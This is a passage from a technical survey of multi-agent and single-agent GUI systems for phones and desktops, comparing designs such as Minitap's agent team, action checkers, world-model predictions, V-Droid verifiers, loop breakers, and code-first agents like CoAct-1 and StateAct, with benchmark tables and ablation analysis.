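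Some of the mechanisms rarely detected a problem. The loop detector triggered in only 22 of the team's 232 runs across all 116 tasks. The text comparison found 14 mismatches in 387 checks, and the agent then entered the right text after only two of them. Other mechanisms may overlap. For example, the Orchestrator and the goal verifier can both catch work that the Cortex wrongly treats as finished, so one may compensate for the other.

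The first version of the paper reported very different results, with 100% success for the full system and losses of 12 points without one-at-a-time execution, 11 without the combined screenshot and listing, and 8 without the scratchpad. None of those losses reappeared in the new runs, but the loss from merging the roles did, at 26 points compared with 21 in the first version. This makes it the most dependable of the original ablation results.

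### Time and cost on AndroidWorld

The median time of 137 seconds, against the team's 281, was for the bare single agent. Favreau and colleagues do not report a median time, cost or pass@2 score for the merged agent on AndroidWorld, though these figures would be most useful for that version. They do report how long each version occupied the emulators, which was 27.9 hours for the team's 180 runs and 21.4 hours for the merged agent.

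That is 30% more device time for the team, but the totals include attempts that the researchers had to restart because of infrastructure failures. The team needed 248 attempts to complete its 180 runs and the merged agent needed 188, so the real difference is probably smaller. Device time is also a poor measure of cost, because a team can make several model calls between two taps. The standard team cost $1.32 per task. Both sides had the same limits, but there is no evidence that they cost the same.

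### Why the merged agent did worse

Favreau and colleagues suggest that each agent in the team works better because it has less to read. The Planner doesn't see a log of taps, and the Cortex makes decisions without seeing the Planner's reasoning. They designed the team around six types of failure, in three groups, that they had seen in an early single agent.

For the revision, they checked how common these types were in the bare agent's 105 failed runs. Two models from different companies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each read every failed run and chose one cause. The models disagreed on 36 runs, and one author settled those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59, so the labels are approximate.

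| Group | Failed runs | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Managing context | 12 (11%) | Lost track of completed steps (10); acted on an outdated screen (2); confused by planning notes mixed with action logs (0) |
| Reliable execution | 9 (9%) | Text entry failed (9); actions too slow (0) |
| Recovering from errors | 22 (21%) | Repeated a failing action (20); stopped after an unexpected error (2) |
| None of these | 62 (59%) | Misread the screen or missed the target (31); misunderstood the task (7); stopped too early (5); environment or scoring fault (6); other (13) |

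The first version of the paper attributed 38% of failures to context, 41% to execution and 21% to recovery, which accounted for all of them. Under the new labels, 59% of failures fit none of the types that motivated the design. The judges found no cases of confusion from mixing plans with action logs, the problem that separate contexts address most directly.

The original three groups also can't fully account for the team's advantage over the bare agent. A team that avoided every failure in those groups, and no others, would still have failed 62 times. The actual team failed 37 times, so on balance at least 25 of the failures it avoided must have been of other kinds. Better vision might explain some of them, since the bare agent had no screenshots and its most common failure was misreading the screen or missing the target. But the team lost only 3.3 points when the researchers took away its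 combined view, so vision is unlikely to explain all of them.

These labels describe the bare agent, so they are only indirect evidence about the merged one. Several differences besides the team's shorter contexts could explain why the merged agent did worse than the team. The team has an explicit list of subgoals and an agent that questions whether each is complete. The merged agent also lacked a working loop detector. The team did not need the detector, but a single agent may need it more, since repeated actions were the bare agent's most common failure after perception errors.

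Tuning may also have contributed to the gap. The team is the company's working system, and the merged agent was built from it for comparison. The gap might have been smaller if the developers had spent as long improving the merged agent's instructions.

### The same comparison on short web exercises

The gap disappears on the short web exercises of MobileMiniWoB++, which Minitap had not used while developing the system. The paper reports results for all 92 exercises and for a subset of 62.

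| Version | Success on 62 exercises | Success on all 92 | Cost per task, all 92 | Median time, all 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 70.2% | 64.1% | $0.54 | 96 s |
| Merged agent | 78.2% | 70.7% | $0.34 | 38 s |
| Bare agent | 50.0% | 46.7% | $0.20 | 26 s |

On the 62 exercises, the merged agent scored eight points higher than the team. The difference is not significant, but there is no sign here of the 26-point loss on AndroidWorld. The merged agent was also cheaper, at $0.38 per task against the team's $0.63, according to the paper's main text. The average costs over all 92 exercises are slightly lower for both. The team's median time was two and a half times the merged agent's.

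The other mechanisms mattered more on the 62 exercises, where the merged agent beat the bare one by 28 points, compared with 12 on AndroidWorld. Many of these exercises depend on how something looks or where it is on the page, which would make the bare agent's lack of vision especially limiting.

Dividing the work may help on long tasks and be wasted effort on short ones. But Minitap developed its team on AndroidWorld and not on MobileMiniWoB++, so the team's instructions may suit AndroidWorld's apps particularly well. That would produce the same pattern even if task length made no difference. Long tasks on a benchmark new to the company would separate the two explanations, but the study includes no such tasks.

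### Which agent needs the strong model

The researchers also varied the models while keeping the team's structure. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong model and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as the weak one. The standard team falls in between, with Gemini in the Cortex and cheaper models elsewhere, such as Llama 4 Scout for the Planner and Llama 3.3 70B for the Executor. Each version again attempted the 90 AndroidWorld tasks twice.

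| Cortex | Other agents | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 78.9% | $1.26 |
| Strong | Weak | 79.4% | $1.12 |
| Strong | Mixture of cheaper models | 79.4% | $1.32 |
| Weak | Mixture of cheaper models | 10.0% | $0.32 |

With a weak model in the Cortex, the team almost always failed, and it occupied the emulators for 69.3 hours, compared with 27.9 for the standard team. Weak models in all the other roles made no measurable difference, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 7.2, so a small loss is still possible. The goal verifier runs on the Cortex's model, so it was weak in the first test and strong in the second.

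The new experiment doesn't include a weak Cortex with strong models in all the other roles. The first version of the paper tested that combination, using the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other roles, and reported 11.2% success. This suggests that strong models elsewhere can't make up for a weak Cortex. The early results may be unreliable, though, because they also showed success falling to between 50% and 58% when just one of the Planner, Orchestrator or Contextor had a weak model, while the new runs showed no visible drop when all three did.

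The first version also claimed that the cheaper mixture cut the cost per task by 32%, but in the new runs the mixture cost slightly more than using the strong model throughout. Weak helpers saved only 11%. The Cortex accounts for most of the cost, so cheaper helpers can't save much, and any extra Cortex calls they cause can cancel the saving.

These results make the 26-point gap more puzzling, because four of the five agents can run on weak models with no visible loss, yet giving their work to the strong model makes the system much worse. The helpers probably improve results by keeping an ordered list of subgoals and limiting what the Cortex has to handle at once, since weak models are unlikely to contribute better judgment than the strong one. Ordinary code might impose some of that structure on a single agent, but the study did not test this.

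### Why the planner seems to matter in one study and not in another

The model-swapping results show that Minitap's Planner can use a weak model without any measurable loss, whereas Wu and colleagues found that their web team gained most from a larger model in the planner. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two planners have different jobs.

The web planner chooses the next step based on each new page, a job that Minitap's team gives to the Cortex. Minitap's own Planner plays a small part. Across the logged runs, the model assigned to it received about 2,200 calls, compared with about 30,500 for the Executor's model.

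Both studies therefore found that the strong model belongs in the role that interprets the current screen and chooses the next action. They differ on the executor, which benefited from a larger model in the web team but could use a weak one in Minitap's. The web executor has to work out which element to click, whereas Minitap's Cortex has usually already named the element and the text, so the Executor only has to format the decision.

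### The final system

After studying this initial system, Favreau and colleagues spent 27 rounds improving it. They kept the same agents and models but added many rules, checks and tools. One new tool reads a long list to its end before the agent counts or compares anything. Another opens each matching item to inspect its details, and a third does arithmetic. The system also turns the request into a checklist at the start, and the goal verifier judges each checklist item separately.

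Some of the changes fix problems caused by dividing the work. The Executor sometimes left out an action that the Cortex had chosen, so code now adds the missing action. The system could also replace a plan before the Cortex had acted on it, so each plan now runs for at least one turn.

For the final evaluation, the researchers used three random seeds that they had fixed in advance and never used during development. The final system succeeded in 98.0% of runs across all 116 tasks, compared with 83.2% for the initial system, and solved 94.0% of tasks in all three runs (pass^3). Seven of the 348 runs failed, each on a different task. The final system was much more reliable than the initial one, which had solved 17 of the 116 tasks in one of its two runs but not the other.

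The new seeds change only the details of each task, so the researchers had already been working on the same types of task. A few of the new rules depend on how a request is worded. For example, a request to save a route through certain places triggers a fixed procedure for entering them.

The final system was also allowed up to an hour and 1,500 steps per task, double the time and almost four times the steps of the initial system. AndroidWorld normally limits an agent to ten steps for each unit of a task's rated complexity, but Minitap's setup bypasses that limit. In 35 of the 341 successful runs, the system used more taps and other device actions than the normal limit allows. Counting those runs as failures would lower mean success to 87.9%, though the system might have used fewer actions under a tighter limit.

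The researchers did not repeat the ablations or the model swaps on the final system, so nobody knows whether merging its roles would still lower its score by 26 points. Many of the improvements, including the list-reading tool, the checklist and the longer time limit, could help a single agent too. On all 92 MobileMiniWoB++ exercises, the final team scored 7.1 points higher than the initial one, a gain of borderline statistical significance. Its score of about 71% is level with the 70.7% that the merged agent reached without any of the improvements.

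## Agents that check steps and results

Many teams include a checker, but removing it made little measurable difference in Mobile-Agent-v2 or Minitap's system. Catching a mistake may not help much if the agent then fails to fix it, as happened with most of the typing errors Minitap's system caught.

### Before an action, after it and at the end of a task

Suppose the agent in the kettle task has opened a chat with the wrong Maria and typed the price. A check before it taps send can prevent the message from going out. A check after the tap can detect the wrong name, but the message has already been sent, so the agent can only send a correction or tell the user. A check at the end of the task has the same problem, and it may lack the shop screenshot needed to confirm the price.

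| When the check runs | What the checker receives | What it can order | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The request, the current screen and one or more proposed actions, sometimes with a prediction of the next screen | A different action, or a stop | Taps that miss and apps that respond unexpectedly, since nothing has happened yet |
| After an action | The action, its purpose, and the screens before and after it | A retry, an undo or a new plan | Messages, payments and deletions that the app cannot take back |
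| At the end of a task | The request and the final screen, often with the history | More work, a new plan, or permission to stop | The same irreversible actions, and mistakes that left no trace on the screens it receives |

Ordinary code, the acting agent or a separate checker can do any of these checks. Only the separate checker adds an agent, so it has to do better than the other two to be worth using. Some systems also run the whole task several times and use a judge to choose among the attempts.

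### What one check and one retry can gain

A simple model shows when a check reduces errors. Suppose a checker reviews every action once, the agent tries again whenever the checker objects, and nothing checks the retry. Let

- e be the share of actions that are wrong at first,
- r be the share of wrong actions that the checker catches,
- f be the share of correct actions that it rejects by mistake (the false-alarm rate),
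- q1 be the chance that the retry is wrong after a caught error, and
- q2 be the chance that the retry is wrong after a false alarm.

The share of steps that end up wrong is then

e(1 − r) + e·r·q1 + (1 − e)·f·q2

The first term covers errors the checker misses, the second covers errors it catches but the agent fails to fix, and the third covers correct actions spoiled by a needless retry.

Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and a checker catches 80% of those errors but also rejects 5% of correct actions. If 5% of retries are also wrong, the error rate per step falls to about 1.4%, and success on a 20-step task rises from 36% to about 75%. But if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so that 80% of retries after a caught error are wrong, the error rate falls only to about 4.4%, and success reaches only about 40%. The checker catches the same share of errors in both cases, but catching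 an error helps only if the agent then tries something different.

Rearranging the formula shows that the check reduces errors only if

e·r·(1 − q1) > (1 − e)·f·q2

False alarms matter because most actions are correct. In this example, the check catches four errors and raises nearly five false alarms per 100 actions. Many false alarms do no harm, but retrying a correct tap on a switch can turn it back off. If half of the retries after false alarms spoiled the step and q1 were still 80%, the remaining error would be 6.6%, higher than with no check.

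The model assumes that the agent can return to an undamaged screen before it retries. For a message already sent, q1 is effectively 1. The model also leaves out the checker's time and tokens.

### How well models judge a single action

*GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that measures both r and f on phone screens. Each of its 1,206 items shows two consecutive screenshots and a purpose, such as opening a certain menu. The model must decide whether the action between the screenshots achieved that purpose. In half of the items, the action did not achieve it.

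| Model | Share of unfulfilled purposes it caught (r) | Share of fulfilled purposes it rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 14% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27% | 7% |

The better detectors on this list also have false-alarm rates far above the 5% assumed above. With GPT-4o's two rates, a 5% step error rate would fall to 1.5% if q1 were 5%, but if q1 were 80% it would stay at 5.0%, even though the checker appears excellent.

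These models are all old now, and newer ones probably do better. But the test may make mistakes look easier to detect than they are. Its unfulfilled purposes describe a different action from the one that took place, and an agent's own mistakes are likely to be subtler.

### Comparing two screenshots on a desktop

Changes on desktop screens are harder to interpret than changes on phone screens because desktop screens are larger and more crowded. A click may only make a thin text cursor appear in a document, or it may change many parts of a page at once. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines 223 failed runs of a team with a planner, an executor and a checker, and attributes 61 of the failures to the checker. In 43 of those, the checker misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the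 changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

Their improved checker therefore separates the two questions:

1. Code compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered red boxes around the changed regions in both. It also marks where the click landed.
2. A model describes the change in each box and labels it as relevant or as noise, such as the clock moving on. It receives only the literal action, for example "click at (519, 232)". Without the purpose, it is less likely to describe what should have happened.
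3. After the system removes the noise, the model receives the remaining evidence, both screenshots and the purpose, and decides whether the action worked.

The researchers compared this two-stage checker with an ordinary one in the same team, using OSWorld-Verified (a corrected version of OSWorld) and WindowsAgentArena (154 Windows tasks). The success rates below are averages of three runs.

| Base model | OSWorld-Verified, ordinary checker | OSWorld-Verified, two-stage checker | WindowsAgentArena, ordinary checker | WindowsAgentArena, two-stage checker |
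|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-32B | 37.8% | 44.9% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.4% | 38.4% | 31.6% | 37.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| Seed-1.8 | 44.9% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

The gains are consistent, and the standard deviation between runs was never much above one point. On OSWorld-Verified, the two-stage checker used about 15% more tokens and 16% more time per task, even though the agents took 11.5% fewer steps. In the runs with GUI-Owl-32B, people judged 87.5% of the two-stage checker's verdicts correct, compared with 80.4% of the ordinary checker's.

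Some of the gain may come from the extra model call. With GUI-Owl-32B, using two calls without the red boxes raised success from 37.9% to 42.1%, while using the boxes with one call raised it only to 38.1%. The full method, which combines both, reached 44.8%. Ma and colleagues did not test the team without a checker, so the study shows how much a better checker helps but not how much the team gains from having one.

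Two tasks illustrate the terms of the formula that depend on a retry. In one, the agent had to turn the 2 in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked in the right place, but the ordinary checker missed the small text cursor and reported a failure, so the agent clicked the same place four times and never finished. In the other, the agent filled the right spreadsheet cell but erased others. The ordinary checker approved the edit because it looked only at the target cell. The two-stage checker rejected it, so the agent undid the edit and succeeded on its second try.

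Better detection did not always lead to a repair. When an agent dragged text instead of a table down a slide, the two-stage checker reported the failure, but the agent neither undid the move nor changed its approach. The checker could also misinterpret good evidence. It detected that a file's name had become "export.jpg.jpg" but treated the extra ending as harmless.

### Judging an action by its predicted result

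A check before an action can use a predicted result, since there is no real screenshot of the next screen yet. The prediction can come from a world model, which is trained to predict the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on AndroidWorld in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* The agent proposed three actions, the world model predicted the result of each, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the most promising one.

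Each prediction was a short text about what would change, a full description of the next screen, or an image of that screen that the system rendered from predicted code. The agents ran in either M3A, the single-agent design from the original AndroidWorld study, or the newer Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which reasons and reflects more.

| Agent | No predictions | Text about changes | Full description | Rendered image |
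|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| M3A, Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| M3A, Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| M3A, GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5, Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.2% | 55.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% |

With Mobile-Agent-v3.5 as the agent, every kind of prediction lowered success, by between two and seven of the 116 tasks. The smallest of these losses could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues explain that even when the agent had already proposed the right action, the world model could predict a wrong screen and lead the judge to reject that action for a worse one. Rendered images caused particular trouble in typing and editing tasks because they could miss small changes in text.

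Text predictions improved Gemini 3 Flash's results by 16 or 17 points. Part of this gain may come from having more proposals, because the experiment did not include a version where the judge chooses among three actions without predicted screens. Run time more than tripled with text predictions and rose about ninefold with images.

Small agents were also so confident that they rarely proposed alternatives. On recorded phone tasks, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B a full description of the predicted next screen and asked it to reconsider its action. Its correction rate was only 15%, compared with 47% when they asked it to reconsider only the least certain steps, about 13% of the total.

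Predictions were more useful when they came before the agent chose an action. The same model chose the right action in 70% of steps, up from 56%, when it had rendered predictions for every element on the screen. This used about 55 times as many tokens, which makes it impractical for most purposes.

### Scoring every possible action

Phone screens have few enough controls that a model can score every action instead of proposing some. In *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), code uses the accessibility tree to list every possible tap, scroll and text entry, then adds general actions such as going back, for a total of about 50 candidates per step. A verifier, a trained version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, scores each candidate by how likely it is to help with the task, and the system performs the one with the highest score.

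Training compares the correct action with each wrong one on the same screen. The quantity that it minimises is

loss = −log σ(score of correct action − score of wrong action)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the correct action's score rises above the other. A screen with N possible actions yields N − 1 such comparisons, so the method extracts many training examples from a single step.

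Dai and colleagues trained the same base model in three ways on about 1,100 task steps. The version trained as a verifier, which scores possible actions, completed 47.4% of AndroidWorld tasks. A version that chose from a numbered list of actions completed 35.8%, and one that wrote out its reasoning and action completed 27.4%. This is good evidence for using a small trained model to score actions. Without training, the same model completed no tasks as a verifier. GPT-4, also untrained, completed 34.5% as a verifier and 29.6% when it wrote its own actions, but this difference of about six tasks could be due to chance.

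The verifier reached a 59.5% success rate with its full training data, but only 52.2% without the examples of backing out of wrong screens. These examples made up about 2.5% of the training data, because a model trained on too many of them kept pressing the back button. The model took 0.7 seconds to choose an action because it can score the candidates in parallel and each score needs only one token of output.

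In V-Droid, the verifier makes the decisions instead of reviewing a separate executor's work. The system still depends on a second model, GPT-4, to summarise each action and its effect. Success fell to 40.0% when a plain list of past actions replaced those summaries. A compact record of progress was very important in V-Droid, as it was in Mobile-Agent-v2.

### Training reflection into one model

Developers can also train the acting model to notice and correct its own mistakes instead of adding a separate checker. They usually begin by training the model to find and describe what is on a screen. On the screenshot test described earlier, an 8-billion-parameter model caught 51% of unfulfilled purposes before this basic training and only 22% after it. When Wu, Ma and colleagues added reflection exercises to the training, the model caught 94%, with a false-alarm rate of 18%.

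They also measured how often a model corrects itself when told it was wrong. The model had to find a described element on a screen and, if it missed, try again with its wrong answer in view. The ordinary model fixed about 6% of its mistakes on the second try, and the one with reflection training fixed about 19%, so q1 in the formula was about 94% and 81%, respectively. These are the hardest cases for each model, so low rates are unsurprising, but a checker's objections lead to this same kind of retry.

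Without reflection training, the model found the element more often in three independent attempts (87.2%) than in one attempt followed by two retries informed by a warning (84.8%). After reflection training, the retries with a warning did better, at 89.6% compared with 87.4% for independent attempts.

After basic training, developers usually train a model on successful demonstrations, which contain few mistakes. To teach recovery during whole tasks, the researchers rewrote the request in a recorded demonstration so that a correct action became a mistake, then supplied a suitable next step. The model later practised on emulated phones, and another model found the first mistake in each failed run and wrote corrections. The success rate on a set of harder phone tasks rose from 14.6% without any reflection data to 23.6% with the altered demonstrations, and to 34.7% when the corrections were added.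 Part of the last gain may come from the examples of correct actions in the corrections rather than from learning to reflect.

The finished model needs no extra model call to check its work. It completed 34.5% of AndroidWorld tasks, about the same as the 33.0% completed by UI-TARS-7B, a model of similar size. The study did not test whether the finished model does better than the same base model with a separate checker.

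### How well models judge finished tasks

End-of-task checkers sometimes approve unfinished work and sometimes send finished work back. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured both errors on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. When the ordinary language-model judges called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Used as a final check, such a judge would send back at least a third of finished tasks, and the agent might then spoil them.

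By contrast, Kev-4B, a small model trained to output only a score, recognised 88% of successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it approved were successful. Models of this kind also did poorly at finding unwanted side effects. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, were between 6.5% and 35.3%.

Model judges do better with a written checklist of what success requires. On *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, a model with a checklist agreed with human markers on 97 of 100 runs. But a checklist can't supply evidence that is missing from the screen. On desktop tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) gave a model judge and a set of coded checks the same checklists. The judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 tasks, and the coded checks matched it on 113. For example, a terminal window may show only the last few lines of a result, while code can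 inspect the result itself. A checker working for a real user often has neither a checklist written in advance nor access to the app's data.

A high catch rate can be meaningless unless it is compared with the rate at which the judge flags correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, which involved no app or web control. The judge received only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, although nothing it received could have revealed them. It flagged the original, correct runs at exactly the same rate, so the difference between the two rates (r − f in the formula) was zero.

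### Loops and false endings

Agents often repeat themselves or declare an unfinished task done, both of which leave clear signs. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) built safeguards against these failures for desktop agents in *VLAA-GUI*.

Their completion check turns the request into a list of visible conditions. When the main agent believes it has met them all, a separate judge rereads the request and requires evidence for each one. In one task, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The judge rejected the agent's first claim of success because the numbers were still grey and the file was unsaved. It rejected the second because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the work only after the agent saved the file.

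The loop breaker first applies two simple rules. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch methods, for instance from a click to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps for less obvious loops and can forbid the repeated action.

The table shows success on OSWorld-Verified with the full system and with one safeguard removed.

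| Base model and step limit | Full system | Without completion check | Without loop breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 63.1% | 66.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 68.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | 71.1% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 71.7% | 68.8% | 71.6% |

With Gemini 3 Flash and 50 steps, the completion check lowered success by almost three percentage points, or ten tasks out of 361. The check may have used up steps that the agent needed, but this difference could also be chance, as could most of the others in the table. On WindowsAgentArena, the check raised Gemini's success from 51.3% to 60.4% with the same step limit, mainly because the agent completed more office tasks.

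The loop breaker helped Gemini more than Sonnet, which got into loops about half as often. With 100 steps, the completion check reduced the number of tasks that ended with the agent wrongly declaring success only from 105 to 91 for Sonnet and from 102 to 100 for Gemini. These tasks still made up 92% of Sonnet's failures and 86% of Gemini's.

Small models often ignore such warnings. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) adapted the loop breaker and the final judge for desktop tasks with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model small enough to run locally. After a warning about a loop, the agent repeated the same action 61.5% of the time. After the judge rejected its claim that it was done, it repeated the claim 73.4% of the time.

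Their own system, CANDID, samples extra actions instead of giving written feedback. When a rule detects a possible loop and the model confirms it, the system samples four more actions from the same model, discards those that continue the loop and performs one of the rest. When the agent declares the task done, the system samples four more actions and lets it stop only if all four also declare it done. The same model supplies every action and makes every choice, so CANDID is still a single agent by the usual convention.

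| Version | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 35.3% |
| With written loop warnings | 37.0% |
| With written feedback from the final judge | 34.2% |
| With both kinds of feedback | 35.8% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |

CANDID took 10% more time and 19% more input tokens than the agent alone. Sampling extra actions at every step, instead of only at loops and endings, lowered success to 23.5%. CANDID's gain came more from different actions than from better judgment, since requiring all samples to agree stopped only 26% of false endings in a separate analysis, and the judge with written feedback stopped 15%.

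## Specialist agents for clicking, coding and routine steps

Developers can also divide the executor's work. One model can locate targets on the screen, an agent can write code where clicking would be slow, or a small, cheap model can handle routine steps and leave hard decisions to a large one.

Adding a specialist agent usually also adds an ability, such as better-trained clicking or running code. If the team then scores higher, the gain may come entirely from that ability and not from dividing the work. To tell which, researchers can swap the specialist's model while keeping the team the same, or give the specialist's tools to the main agent.

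### A separate model for finding the target

In the desktop system of Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent S2*, the model that chooses an action doesn't supply coordinates, since a well-chosen click can still miss its target. A manager divides the request into subgoals, and a worker chooses each action and describes its target in words. The worker then sends the action to one of three tools:

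- A visual grounding model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, takes the screenshot and the description and returns coordinates.
- A text-recognition program takes the first and last words of a passage and returns the coordinates of both ends, so that the worker can select exactly that text.
- A piece of code takes a list of spreadsheet cells with their new values and writes them directly.

Of the three, only the visual model counts as an agent. If a click misses, the worker can reword its description or try another tool.

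On 65 OSWorld tasks, this mixture of tools raised success from 27.7% to 30.8% with a 15-step limit and from 33.8% to 38.5% with a 50-step limit. These gains amount to two and three tasks, so they could easily be due to chance. The researchers also removed each of the two coded tools and reran tasks in which the worker had used it. The share of subgoals completed fell from 70.6% to 65.2% without text recognition and from 73.7% to 69.4% without the spreadsheet tool. The number of agents stayed the same, so these losses, if they are real, come from removing a kind of action.

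Swapping the visual model tests the effect of training. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained to locate screen elements did better in that role than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger general model.

*Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger differences between executors. The researchers trained LAMO-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to fill several roles in a team. They tested it as the executor on 39 OSWorld tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, and the team succeeded on 38.5%. The same team with InfiGUI-R1-3B, a model of the same size, as the executor succeeded on 10.3%, or 11 fewer tasks. On AndroidWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.0% alone and 60.3% with LAMO-3B carrying out its instructions, probably in large part because LAMO-3B clicked more accurately.

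LAMO-3B also allows a comparison between a single agent and a team that uses the same model and the same kinds of action. The single agent completed 50.0% of the short web exercises in MiniWoB++. The team, in which the model acted as observer, planner, allocator and executor in turn, completed 60.9% but made four model calls per step instead of one. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 92 exercises, so the gain would be ten exercises and could still be chance. Minitap's team, which used a much stronger main model, did no better than its merged agent on the phone version of these exercises.

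Newer models may not need a separate grounding model on phones. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) ran several systems on AndroidWorld with the same recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Two systems that add a trained grounding model, SeeAct-V and MobileWorld PE, succeeded in 87.9% and 91.4% of runs. M3A, a single agent that picks elements by number from a list, succeeded in 88.8%. M3A's score varied by several points between random seeds, so these results show no clear advantage for the extra model. An app that doesn't list its elements would be a harder test for M3A.

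### Writing code instead of clicking

Some tasks that take dozens of clicks need only a few lines of code, such as resizing every image in a set of folders. Song, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CoAct-1*, built a desktop team around this idea. An orchestrator, running on OpenAI's o3 model, receives the request and a screenshot but cannot act on the computer itself. It chooses the next subtask and assigns it to one of two agents:

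- The programmer writes a Python or Bash script, runs it, reads the output and revises the script if necessary, for up to 20 rounds. It suits work on files, data and settings.
- The GUI operator clicks and types for up to 25 steps. It runs on a model that OpenAI trained specifically to operate computers.

The programmer and the GUI operator start each subtask with an empty history. When either agent finishes, another model summarises what it did. The orchestrator receives the summary and a new screenshot, then chooses the next subtask.

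CoAct-1 completed 60.8% of OSWorld tasks, the best result at the time. It took an average of 10.15 steps on the tasks it solved, compared with 15.22 for GTA-1, another leading system. These counts include scripts, clicks and other operations on the computer, but not the orchestrator's own model calls.

| Version | Success on OSWorld | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GUI operator's model alone, 100-step limit | 31.4% | 6.14 |
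| CoAct-1 with only the programmer | 35.7% | 1.14 |
| CoAct-1 with only the GUI operator | 50.7% | 11.20 |
| Full CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 10.15 |

Compared with the GUI operator's model alone, success rose by 19 points when the orchestrator directed that model and by another 10 when the programmer joined, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any code. The 19 points may come from dividing the work or simply from adding o3, a much better reasoner. The choice of orchestrator matters, because replacing o3 with the smaller o4-mini in that role lowered the full team's score to 43.4%. Replacing the programmer's o4-mini with o3 made little difference (58.7%).

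The other 10 points probably come from code. Office tasks, where scripts are especially useful, improved from 43.5% to 64.8%, while tasks in image and code editors improved by only two points. Code did much less to reduce the number of steps, as the version without a programmer already averaged 11.20.

Song and colleagues did not test a single o3 agent that could both write scripts and click. Such an agent might have gained just as much from code without a separate programmer agent.

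### Code first, with the screen as a fallback

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) makes code the default. Its main agent has a command line, Python and a file editor, but no mouse or keyboard. It works on what the paper calls program state, which means the files, databases and page structure behind the screen. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may show a total of 1,240 but not whether the cell contains a formula or just a number, which code can check by reading the cell.

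The main agent calls a screen-operating subagent only if it cannot reach the data through code, or if the task needs an action that is only possible on the screen, such as dragging an object across a canvas. A different subagent handles websites, mostly through the page's structure. At the end, a checker inspects the saved result without reading the main agent's account of its work.

On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, StateAct's main agent called the screen subagent on 1.1% of its steps, in 28 tasks. But subagents of all kinds made about 98 of the 155 model calls in an average task.

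The table compares StateAct with its base model, Claude Opus 4.8, working alone through screenshots. It also includes StateAct's scores with SFR-CUA, a 31-billion-parameter Salesforce model, in place of Opus as the screen subagent. MobileWorld's phone tasks are longer than AndroidWorld's, and most use several apps. All scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 alone | SFR-CUA alone | StateAct, Opus as subagent | StateAct, SFR-CUA as subagent |
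|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 69.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% | 84.1% |
| MobileWorld | 51.3% | 48.7% | 70.1% | 68.4% |
| WindowsAgentArena | 41.6% | 40.9% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 80.9% | 66.9% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 7.6% | 61.6% | 43.2% |

The gains are largest on phones. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks fully completed rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, a difference of about seven tasks that could be due to chance. The cost per task fell from about $72 to about $7.80, partly because the main agent no longer processes a long series of screenshots.

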